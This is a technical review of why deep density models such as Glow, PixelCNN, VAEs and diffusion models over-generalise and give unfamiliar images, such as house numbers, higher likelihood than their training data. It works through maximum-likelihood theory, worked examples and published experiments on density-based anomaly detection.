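# Over-generalisation in density models: why anomalies near the training data receive high likelihood

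## Judging inputs by the density a model assigns them

A density model learns from examples how concentrated such inputs are in each region of the input space. A low density can then be used as a sign that a new input is unlike the examples. This test often fails with deep density models, because they give unfamiliar inputs a density as high as that of their training data, or higher. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the training photographs.

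An input is in-distribution, or an inlier, if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or an anomaly, if it comes from a different one. A model over-generalises when it places probability, and so density, on regions where the true distribution has little or none. The house numbers are an example of likelihood inversion, in which OOD inputs receive higher likelihoods on average than inliers. Researchers dispute whether over-generalisation explains this inversion.

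Anomalies also differ in their distance from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes near OOD inputs, which lie close to the boundary of the training set and are easily confused with inliers, from far OOD inputs, which lie well away from it and should be easy to detect. But distance in pixels can disagree with distance in meaning. In an example from *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020), a white cat is closer to a dog, pixel for pixel, than to other cats. House numbers differ in content from the training photographs, but their pixel statistics fall within the same range, so they pose a different problem from an anomaly that lies just outside the training data.

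### Bishop's proposal

Using density to guard a network against unfamiliar inputs dates back to at least 1994. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) addressed the difficulty engineers in industry had in showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs that differ significantly from the training data were an important potential source of error. Bishop described a quantitative measure of novelty, studied how it relates to the reliability of the network's outputs, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with other fluids.

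The version of the method used in later work fits a density $p(x)$ to the training inputs, sets a threshold $\tau$, and makes no prediction for any input whose density is below $\tau$. Nalisnick and colleagues reason that a classifier was probably trained on too few examples in a low-density region to decide reliably there. A classifier alone may give no warning of this. They cite a network that confidently assigns a handwritten digit to the wrong class when the image is simply rotated.

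Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points where the density of normal data is at most $\tau$, and they choose $\tau$ so that only a small fraction $\alpha$ of normal data falls among them. In practice, one computes the model's density for a set of normal inputs and uses the $\alpha$-quantile as the threshold. With 1,000 inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is roughly the fiftieth-lowest density. If normal data follow a standard Gaussian, the accepted region for the same $\alpha$ is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and $\tau$ is about 0.058, the density at its two ends.

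This calculation uses only normal data, so the threshold fixes the rate of false alarms, while the rate of missed anomalies depends on the densities the model gives to inputs it never saw in training. Ruff and colleagues suggest a larger $\alpha$ where missing an anomaly is especially harmful, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, but warn that it brings more false alarms, which are a burden for systems that monitor a constant stream of data. Raising $\alpha$ helps only if anomalies have lower densities than most inliers. If 95% of the anomalies lie above the median density of the inliers, a detector that rejects half of all normal inputs still catches only 5% of the anomalies.

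Some statisticians object to estimating a full density in order to detect anomalies. A detector needs only one boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, whereas a full density contains the boundaries for every possible threshold, and learning all of them takes more data. This objection led to one-class methods, which learn the single boundary directly. The advantage of a density is that it also ranks inputs by how anomalous they are.

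### Densities, log-likelihoods and scores

A density is not a probability. If a quantity spreads evenly over an interval of length 0.1, its density there is 10, a value that no probability can take. A probability comes from integrating the density over a region,

$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx,$$

so a stretch of length 0.01 inside that interval has probability 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A very high density over a very small region can amount to almost no probability.

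The density of an image with thousands of dimensions is often too large or too small for a computer to represent, so practitioners work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood $\log p(x)$. A density of 10 has a natural logarithm of about 2.3, and a density of 0.01 has one of about −4.6. The logarithm preserves order, so a threshold on the log-likelihood rejects the same inputs as the matching threshold on the density.

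Image likelihoods are usually reported in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of dimensions. A lower value means the image is more likely. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so a base-2 log-likelihood of −9,216 is 3 bits per dimension. A model that treated all 256 brightness values as equally likely in every dimension would score 8. Dividing by the number of dimensions makes large differences look small. A gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits for the whole image, so one density is more than $10^{92}$ times the other.

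Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density could grow without limit by concentrating on them. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore train all their models with random noise added to the inputs. If the noise is uniform over one brightness step, the noisy versions of an image fill a small cube, and their average log-density is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to that cube. The reported numbers are then closer to log-probabilities.

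Researchers evaluate a detector on a mixture of inliers and anomalies. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure, which is to vary the detection threshold, plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and take the area under the curve. This area, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random anomaly ranks as more anomalous than a random inlier. For example, if the anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, and two inliers score 1 and 3 while two anomalies score 2 and 4, the anomaly ranks higher in three of the four inlier-anomaly pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that inliers tend to rank as more anomalous than anomalies, as happens under a strong likelihood inversion.

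### Fitting a density by maximum likelihood

Most density models learn by maximum likelihood: training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average log-likelihood of the training inputs as high as possible. The same procedure minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true data distribution $p^*$ to the model $p_\theta$, a measure of how badly the model describes the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \int p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx = -H[p^*] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

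The entropy $H[p^*]$ does not depend on $\theta$, so every gain in expected log-likelihood lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.74 bits. Because $p^*$ is unknown, training replaces the expectation with an average over the training inputs. These inputs all come from the data distribution, so training controls the density elsewhere only indirectly, if at all.

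Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that a sufficiently flexible model trained on this objective without regularisation converges on the empirical distribution, a set of infinitely narrow spikes on the training points. This optimum is useless for judging new inputs because they all have a density of zero, including inliers. A usable density model has to spread probability beyond the training points, and its architecture and regularisation largely determine where that probability goes.

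### How deep models yield a density

Older estimators count training points in bins, or place a small bump of density on each point and add up the bumps. They work fairly well when the data has few dimensions, but the number of samples they need for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Deep models are an attempt to avoid that growth.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$ with a simple known density $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of $x$ exactly:

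$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ expands a small volume around $x$. In one dimension, with $f(x) = 2x$, the density at $x = 0$ is 0.399 × 2 = 0.798, because the inputs occupy half the width of the Gaussian and are therefore twice as dense. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow use coupling layers to make the determinant easy to compute. Each layer leaves half of the dimensions unchanged, then scales and shifts the other half by amounts that neural networks compute from the unchanged half. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors.

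Autoregressive models put the dimensions in a fixed order and predict each from those before it, so that $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. PixelCNN does this for images, pixel by pixel. If it gave every actual pixel value a probability of 1/8, the image would score 3 bits per dimension. The likelihood is exact, but generating samples is slow because the values must be generated one at a time.

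In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a decoder network turns a short vector $z$ of hidden variables into an input and adds noise. The density of $x$ is an integral over all possible $z$, which is too expensive to compute. A second network, the encoder, supplies a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the values of $z$ that could have produced $x$, and this yields a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

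The first term is higher when the input is reconstructed more accurately, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$. The bound can be loose, so an input may score low because its density is low, because the encoder handles it poorly, or both.

Diffusion models turn noise into data gradually. In training, a network learns the gradient of the log-density of data at many levels of added noise, an objective that differs from maximum likelihood. From these gradients one can build a differential equation that carries noise to data along smooth paths with velocity $u_t$, which makes the model a flow in continuous time. Following an input $x_1$ back to its noise point $x_0$ gives its density,

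$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot u_t(x_t)\,dt,$$

up to the error of the numerical integration. Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family of image generators, provide no usable density, and Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their comparison for that reason.

### The data manifold

Real inputs occupy a very small part of the input space. An image with random pixel values looks like static, and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The training data concentrate around a lower-dimensional surface called the data manifold. If they lie very close to it, the true density can be practically zero even a short distance from the surface.

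Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 points in a plane, scattered with a little noise around two crescent-shaped curves, one large and one small. The curves are one-dimensional, and the anomalies are points off them. A single Gaussian covers both crescents with one ellipse. An estimator that puts a bump of the same width on every point blurs the crescents, because no single width suits both sizes. RealNVP is the most flexible of the three, but its density still joins the crescents across the gap. All three fits over-generalise, which is visible on a plot in two dimensions, but data with 3,072 dimensions cannot be plotted this way. A flow also has as many dimensions in $z$ as in $x$, so it cannot simply discard the directions that lead off the surface.

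### Where density scores serve as detectors

Medical researchers adopted the approach for monitoring as early as industry did. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a system's normal states and used departures from it to find epileptic seizures in a recording. Engineers have used similar mixtures in predictive maintenance to represent a machine's typical states. For deep models, the usual proposal is to put a filter in front of a classifier, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can abstain, recommends using a density model as this separate novelty rejector. However, Yang and colleagues judge that generative models are hard to train for OOD detection and often perform worse than methods based on the classifier itself.

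A false alarm takes up someone's time, but a missed anomaly reaches the system the filter is meant to protect. Yang and colleagues describe a driving system that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets an object unlike anything in its training data. If the detector classes the object as familiar, the system does not hand over control. In medical image classification, the filter should hold back scans that deviate from the training distribution. If it misses one, the classifier produces an ordinary-looking diagnosis that nobody has a reason to check.

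Teaching materials still present density as the natural way to detect anomalies. Duarte and colleagues introduce density estimation for anomaly detection with the expectation that OOD data will receive lower density, then report that this often fails in high dimensions and that even a perfect density estimate cannot guarantee good detection. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes for students at Groningen call density estimation the best possible method in theory, because points outside the training set would have zero density, but warn that the log-densities of inliers and anomalies commonly overlap. The theoretical argument depends on that zero density, but a flow with a Gaussian base distribution gives every point in the input space a positive density.

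## Why maximum likelihood places density beyond the data

A density that is positive everywhere assigns some probability to regions where no data occur. In *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) attribute the extent of this over-generalisation to the training objective.

An exact definition needs a set of places where data do not occur. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, take all points where the true density is at most $\epsilon$, a number that is zero or negligibly small. The mass that the model $p_\theta$ places there is

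$$e = \int_{\{x\,:\,p^*(x)\le\epsilon\}} p_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

A model over-generalises to the extent that $e$ exceeds the true distribution's mass in the same set. That mass is zero when $\epsilon = 0$.

### What the objective measures

Maximum likelihood evaluates the model only at training inputs. It doesn't check whether samples from the model are plausible, which would require the unknown $p^*$. Total probability is one, so any mass the model places elsewhere lowers the likelihood of the training inputs. As Lucas and colleagues point out, this penalty depends on how much mass leaves the training data, not on where it goes.

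*Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and two candidate models both have density 0.9 there. The first spreads its remaining probability from 2 to 6, at density 0.025, and the second places it between 7 and 8, at density 0.1. Every possible training set has the same likelihood under both. With a threshold of 0.05, however, the first model accepts only the true interval, while the second also accepts everything between 7 and 8. The true density would have a higher likelihood than either candidate, so the example concerns models that cannot represent the true density exactly.

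The maximum likelihood objective alone does not determine how a model spreads probability mass beyond the training data. According to Lucas and colleagues, the architecture controls where the mass goes, and regularisation controls how much of it leaves the training data. Which regions a particular architecture favours is a separate empirical question.

In a VAE, a modelling assumption can determine where the extra density falls. The decoder usually adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel. If it cannot reproduce the training images accurately, maximum likelihood widens the noise until it covers the errors, which also places density on many blurry images that resemble no photograph. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) reports a common belief that VAEs use wide noise to make the model's support reach all the data.

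For regularisation, Bhosale and colleagues derive a lower bound on how fast a smooth density can fall. Let $C_b$ be the lowest model density on the boundary of a high-density region, $S$ the largest gradient of the log-density, and $L$ the fastest rate at which that gradient can change. At a distance $\delta$ from the region,

$$p_\theta(x) \ge C_b\exp\!\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right).$$

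At the boundary, the model's log-density falls at a rate of at most $S$, and this rate can grow by at most $L$ per unit of distance beyond it. With $S = 2$ and $L = 4$, the model's density at a distance $\delta = 0.5$ past the boundary is at least 22% of its value at the boundary, while the true density may drop to zero immediately.

They also varied the smoothness directly, in a diffusion model trained on three narrow clusters on a line. A heavier penalty on the network's weights made the learned gradient smoother and produced more samples in the gaps between clusters, more than six standard deviations from any of them. Training on fewer points had the same effect. Some samples fell in the gaps even without a penalty.

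### The two directions of KL divergence

The divergence that maximum likelihood minimises, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$, averages over the data. The reverse divergence averages over the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*) = \int p_\theta(x)\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p^*(x)}\,dx.$$

The forward divergence becomes very large when the model gives almost no density to a place where data occur, and the reverse becomes very large when the model puts mass where data almost never occur. Suppose the data fall into two clusters with a nearly empty gap between them, and compare a model that spreads its mass evenly with one that covers a single cluster:

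| | Left cluster | Gap | Right cluster | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.51 bits | 1.31 bits |
| One cluster | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.30 bits | 0.91 bits |

The forward divergence is lower for the even spread, although a third of that spread's mass lies in the gap. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, found the same contrast when they fitted a single round Gaussian to a mixture of several. Minimising the forward divergence gave a wide Gaussian with much of its mass in regions without data. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence or one other distance measure gave a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and missed the others. *Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability* (2025) makes use of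 the forward divergence's tendency to cover the whole target, which is an advantage in optimisation.

Placing density beyond the data can make anomaly detection fail completely. In another example from Ben-Kish and colleagues, the data are uniform on two intervals, from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood has mean 0 and variance 19/3, and about 57% of its mass lies in the gap. Its density is 0.159 at the centre of the gap and at most 0.116 anywhere in the data. If the anomalies lie between −1 and 1, they all have a higher density than every inlier, so the AUROC is 0. More data would not help, because this Gaussian is already the best fit to an unlimited sample.

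Minimising the reverse divergence would avoid such a fit, but it requires knowing $p^*$ at the model's own samples. Generative adversarial networks approximate the comparison with $p^*$ by training a second network to tell samples from data. They produce more plausible images but tend to miss whole clusters of the data. Some remedies for over-generalisation penalise samples in a similar way, but use a model that provides a density, which these networks do not.

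### What misplaced mass costs

The price of over-generalising is easy to calculate. Take a model $p$ and move a fraction $e$ of its mass to some other distribution $r$, which gives $q = (1-e)p + e\,r$. For any image $x$,

$$-\log_2 q(x) \le -\log_2 p(x) - \log_2(1-e),$$

with equality where $r$ has no density. Moving the mass therefore costs at most $-\log_2(1-e)$ bits per image, and exactly that if none of it lands on the data. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. Misplacing a tenth of the mass costs 0.15 bits and misplacing half costs 1 bit. Theis and colleagues use the case where 99% of the mass goes to white noise. The loss is at most $\log 100$, which is 4.61 nats or 6.64 bits, although 99 of every 100 samples are then noise.

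CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with 3,072 dimensions per image. A flow that scores 3.464 bits per dimension on it uses about 10,640 bits to encode an average image. If the flow put half its probability mass in the wrong place, it would use one more bit per image, or about 0.0003 bits per dimension, and the reported score would still be 3.464. Theis and colleagues note that log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on images of this size.

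The same bit matters far more for anomaly detection. If $r$ is a good model of house numbers, then $q$ gives every house number at least half the density that $r$ does, which is at most one bit less than the score from a model trained only on house numbers. Half of the samples from $q$ would be house numbers, which would be easy to notice. But if the misplaced share were one in a million, the log-likelihood would fall by only about a millionth of a bit, the samples would look fine, and house numbers would still score only about 20 bits below their value under $r$. This calculation shows that the objective permits misplaced mass, but not that real networks place their mass this way.

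### An example at the edge of the data

Over-generalisation can also upset the ranking right beside the data. Suppose the data are uniform on a square with sides of length 1, so the true density is 1 inside and 0 outside. A kernel estimator averages Gaussian bumps of standard deviation $h$, the bandwidth, centred on the training points. Its expected density is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p(x_1,x_2)] = g(x_1)\,g(x_2), \qquad g(t) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t}{h}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t-1}{h}\right),$$

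where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$. For small $h$ this gives:

| Location | True density | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep inside the square | 1 | 1 |
| Middle of a side | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corner | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half a bandwidth outside the middle of a side | 0 | 0.31 |

A point on a side has neighbours in only half of the directions around it, and a corner in only a quarter. The anomaly just outside the edge has neighbours only on the inner side, but they fill nearly half of the directions around it. It therefore has a higher density than the corner, so no threshold can accept the corner and reject the anomaly.

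Berry and Sauer (2015), in *Density Estimation on Manifolds with Boundary*, derive the same loss of density for curved boundaries in any number of dimensions. An uncorrected estimate at the edge does not converge to the true density, even with unlimited data and a shrinking bandwidth. Their correction estimates how far each point is from the boundary and rescales the bumps to make up for the missing neighbours. It is designed for points within the data's range, so it corrects the low density of inliers at the edge but is not a test for points beyond the edge. Likelihood ratios, which divide by a second density, are another attempt to repair the ranking.

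The error is small on a square but grows quickly with dimension. On the square, a threshold of 0.25 accepts a strip about $0.67h$ wide along each side, and raising it to just above 0.31 rejects only slivers at the corners. In a ten-dimensional cube, the estimate at a corner is 1/1,024 of its value in the interior, and a threshold low enough to accept the corner also accepts points up to $3.1h$ outside the middle of a face. Far more inliers are also near the boundary in ten dimensions. With $h = 0.05$, 19% of the square lies within one bandwidth of its boundary, compared with 65% of the ten-dimensional cube.

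### Density between clusters

A kernel estimator keeps its misplaced mass close to training points, but a normalizing flow can put it in the middle of an empty region. The flow transforms Gaussian noise into data through a continuous, invertible map, which cannot split the connected noise distribution into separate pieces. If the data form separate clusters, some of the probability mass must therefore fall between them.

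A one-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Suppose a flow must map standard Gaussian noise to the two intervals from the earlier example, which are separated by a gap of length 4. The noise values that land in the gap form an interval of width $w$ around zero. They hold about $0.4w$ of the mass, and the flow must stretch them by an average factor of $4/w$. With $w = 0.01$, the gap receives 0.4% of the mass and the stretch is 400. Reducing the mass in the gap to one part in a million would require a stretch of about 1.6 million.

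Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) prove in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* that, in general, if the noise and the data differ in their number of separate pieces or in their holes, a flow can approach the data distribution only if its greatest stretching or squeezing grows without limit. This holds for essentially any training objective. Most flows in use have no fixed limit on stretching and can in principle come arbitrarily close to the data distribution, but extreme stretching makes the inverse, and the density computed from it, numerically unreliable.

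The number of layers limits what a residual flow can represent. On two-dimensional data, Cornish and colleagues found that a residual flow with 10 layers visibly placed mass outside the support, and one with 100 layers did better. They then replaced the single map with a continuous family of maps. The model samples a map at random, with probabilities that depend on the noise point, so a point that one map would send outside the support can go through another map instead. Their 10-layer version fitted the data better than the ordinary 100-layer flow, but it gives only a lower bound on the density, which sampling can tighten. They measured likelihood and did not test anomaly detection.

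Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove that a continuous model with fewer noise clusters than data clusters must give some point a density above a certain threshold when the true density there is below it. The proof relies on assumptions about the noise and the distance between clusters. They also trained RealNVP flows on pairs of crescents, pairs of circles and sets of three spirals. Flows with one fewer noise cluster than shapes placed density between the shapes, connecting them. Flows with one noise cluster for each shape, trained with class labels, generally kept the shapes separate. This remedy requires knowing the number of clusters, which is unknown for a collection of photographs.

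Similar bridges appear in models of scientific data. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data for the QCD chiral phase transition* (2026) reports that a likelihood-trained model recovered two separate peaks but added an artificial bridge between them. The study's other configurations gave visually indistinguishable results. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) finds that flows and diffusion models consistently overestimate the likelihood of rare events between peaks. It argues for explicit mixtures, which can move mass from one cluster to another without passing through the gap.

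Diffusion models also generate samples in the gaps between clusters of training data, although they are not trained by maximum likelihood. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three narrow clusters at 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring clusters, where the true density is practically zero. These samples became rarer with more training data and when the clusters were further apart. Aithal and colleagues think they occur because the network learned a smooth version of a gradient that jumps sharply between clusters.

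*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) disputes that smoothing is the only cause of samples between clusters. It proves that a sampler without added noise can get stuck near the midpoint between two clusters even when it uses the exact gradient, while a sampler that adds noise at each step can escape. In the paper's experiment, one trained network produced far more in-between samples without added noise than with it. The number of such samples is therefore an imperfect measure of the density the network has learned.

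### Memorisation and manifold overfitting

Memorisation, in which the mass collapses onto the training points, is almost the opposite of over-generalisation. Comparing training and test likelihoods reveals memorisation but not over-generalisation, because a model that misplaces half its mass loses one bit of log-likelihood per example on both sets.

A third failure, manifold overfitting, occurs when a model finds the surface on which the data lie but learns the wrong distribution over it. In *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with data at just two points, 30% at −1 and 70% at 1, and a model made of two Gaussians of equal width. Suppose the model gives the points weights of 80% and 20%. These wrong weights lower the average log-likelihood by 0.84 bits per data point, but halving the width of both Gaussians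 raises it by 1 bit. Shrinking the width further increases the likelihood without limit whatever the weights are, so a high likelihood is no longer evidence that the weights are right.

Much larger gains are possible with images. Halving the thickness of the model's density around a surface gains one bit of log-likelihood for every direction that leads off the surface. If photographs with 3,072 dimensions varied in only 20 independent ways, each halving would gain 3,052 bits. Adding noise to the pixels limits how thin the density can get, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found that small amounts of Gaussian noise did not solve the problem in practice.

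A model that overfits in this way has a density close to zero off the surface, so it would reject the anomalies that an over-generalising model accepts. Among points on the surface, however, it can rank rare inputs above common ones, and unlimited data do not remove this error. Unlike a model that memorises its training data, it still gives new inliers high densities. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, adds that even a model that recovers the correct distribution has numerically unstable densities, because they have to rise towards infinity on the surface.

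Real models can also copy some training data and generate implausible inputs at the same time. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on sets of increasing size. The models went from reproducing their training images to producing new ones as the sets grew. Around the transition, a small share of samples were "spurious", meaning that the model generated them repeatedly although they were not in the training set.

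### Whether more data and capacity would remove it

In theory, they would. Lucas and colleagues concede that with unlimited data and an unlimited model, checking the samples is redundant, because any misplaced mass lowers the likelihood of real inputs and the best model has none. Ben-Kish and colleagues give a bound for the approach to that limit. Let $E$ be the region that a threshold $\tau$ wrongly accepts. The estimate there is at least $\tau$ and the true density is zero, so each unit of volume adds at least $\tau$ to the total error:

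$$\mathrm{vol}(E) \le \frac{1}{\tau}\int |\hat p(x) - p^*(x)|\,dx.$$

For the square, the total error is about $3.2h$, so a threshold of 0.25 wrongly accepts an area of at most $12.8h$. The actual area is about $2.7h$. Both the bound and the actual area go to zero as the bandwidth $h$ shrinks, even though the corner still has a lower density than the point half a bandwidth outside the square.

The guarantee depends on conditions that images may not meet. The model family has to be flexible enough to fit the true density, and a single Gaussian can't fit two separate clusters. Keeping the inliers also requires the true density to stay above some fixed level wherever data occur, but photographs include rare and unusual cases where it may be lower. If the data lie exactly on a surface, they have no density in the full space for an estimate to converge to.

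The required accuracy is also far too fine for likelihood scores to confirm. A model that misplaces a fraction $e$ of its mass has a forward divergence of at least $-\log_2(1-e)$ bits. Confirming that $e$ is below 1% would therefore require knowing that the model is within 0.0145 bits of the optimum for a whole image, or about 0.000005 bits per dimension. We can't measure that gap because the optimum is the entropy of the image distribution, which is unknown.

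Even a tiny error can let a vast number of anomalies pass a density threshold. An average CIFAR-10 image takes 10,640 bits under the flow, so its probability is about $2^{-10{,}640}$. If the threshold is set at that probability and the total error is one in a million, or about $2^{-20}$, the bound still allows up to $2^{10{,}620}$ foreign images to pass. Experiments by Aithal and colleagues and by Cornish and colleagues suggest that more data and deeper networks reduce the mass in the gaps. However, both made that comparison on low-dimensional data, and neither measured whether a density threshold became better at rejecting anomalies.

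## Unfamiliar images that score higher than the training data

Until 2018, researchers widely regarded density models as a safeguard against unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues tested that view by training models on one set of images and computing the densities of another set with the same dimensions. They trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10 and scored SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They trained a second Glow on FashionMNIST, small grey images of clothing, and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST. The average scores, in bits per dimension, were:

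| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar set | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Constant image | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images higher density. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN scores lay towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. Overfitting cannot explain it either, because the training images scored only 0.078 bits per dimension better than the test images, and SVHN scored better than both. The Glow model was a reduced version that fitted on one graphics processor, but its CIFAR-10 score of 3.46 bits per dimension was only 0.11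 worse than the original's 3.35, about a tenth of the gap.

A threshold on these densities would easily reject static, because random pixels scored far worse than the 8 bits per dimension of uniform guessing. The same threshold would accept a plain grey square, which scored better than every photograph in the training data.

Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. Another, trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers, CIFAR-10 and the similar set CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet images. The difference was large for house numbers and modest for the two CIFAR sets.

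Unfamiliar images scored lower when the datasets in each pair were swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower likelihoods than digits. The models therefore do not assign higher likelihoods to all unfamiliar images. The choice of pair also matters when evaluating a detector, because a test with house numbers as the normal data would not reveal the fault.

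These scores do not measure how much probability the CIFAR-10 model misplaced. A Glow trained on SVHN itself gives house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, about 1,020 bits per image better than the CIFAR-10 model does. Suppose a model put a share of $2^{-1020}$ of its probability mass into a copy of that SVHN model. By the earlier calculation for mixtures, house numbers would then score 2.389 or better on average, but in practice they would never appear among the samples. A large inversion can therefore occur even when the amount of over-generalisation is too small to measure.

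### What the controls rule out

Nalisnick and colleagues split the flow's log-likelihood into the Gaussian term from the noise space and the log-determinant, or volume term, and plotted each separately. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, but the volume term was so much higher that house numbers had the higher total log-likelihood.

In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) report that the volume term also dominates the ranking of images within CIFAR-10. They compared rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking of test images by Glow's density had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by the volume term and 0.588 with the ranking by the Gaussian term.

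This made the volume term a likely cause of the inversion. Maximum likelihood rewards a large determinant, which encourages the network to be sensitive to small changes in its input, whereas many regularisation methods penalise such sensitivity. To test this, Nalisnick and colleagues built a constant-volume Glow. Its coupling layers shift values but do not scale them, and the remaining layers change volume by the same factor for every image, so the volume term cannot affect the ranking. Images of house numbers still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images, so the inversion can occur without the volume term, even though that term accounts for it in an ordinary Glow.

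The inversion also occurred with RealNVP, and on both pairs of image sets with a PixelCNN and a VAE, which are not flows. The PixelCNN result is more informative than the VAE result. PixelCNN has no volume term, and the version in the experiment assigned a probability to each possible pixel value, so its scores were true log-probabilities of images and the effect is not an artefact of continuous densities. The VAE's lower bound could be looser for CIFAR-10 than for house numbers, but the Glow and PixelCNN likelihoods are exact.

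Stopping training early would not have prevented the inversion either, because CIFAR-10's scores did not overtake SVHN's at any point in the training of an ordinary Glow.

Nalisnick and colleagues then trained five Glows from different starting parameters and averaged their likelihoods. Images of house numbers still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images, by nearly the same margin. Plain averaging therefore doesn't fix the problem, but this experiment is a weak test of whether the models disagree. An average of five likelihoods is at least one fifth of the largest, so its log-likelihood can be at most about 2.3 bits below that of the highest-scoring model. One model that gives an image a high likelihood can keep the average high even if the other four give it a low one.

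Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the inversion independently, with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and scored on SVHN, and reported the same preference for MNIST in models of FashionMNIST. They also trained five models, but scored each input by

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

the mean log-likelihood across the models minus its variance. An image on which the models disagree loses points even if its mean is high. With this score, the house numbers ranked as anomalous. The two ensembles therefore do not contradict each other, because only the second penalises disagreement. Choi and colleagues were surprised that it worked, since in their calculations with simple Gaussians the score had the same weakness as the likelihood.

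Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the higher likelihood of the house-number images to their smaller pixel variance, and declined to conclude that the models were defective. They advised against using densities to recognise familiar inputs until researchers understood this effect better.

### Diffusion models and flow matching

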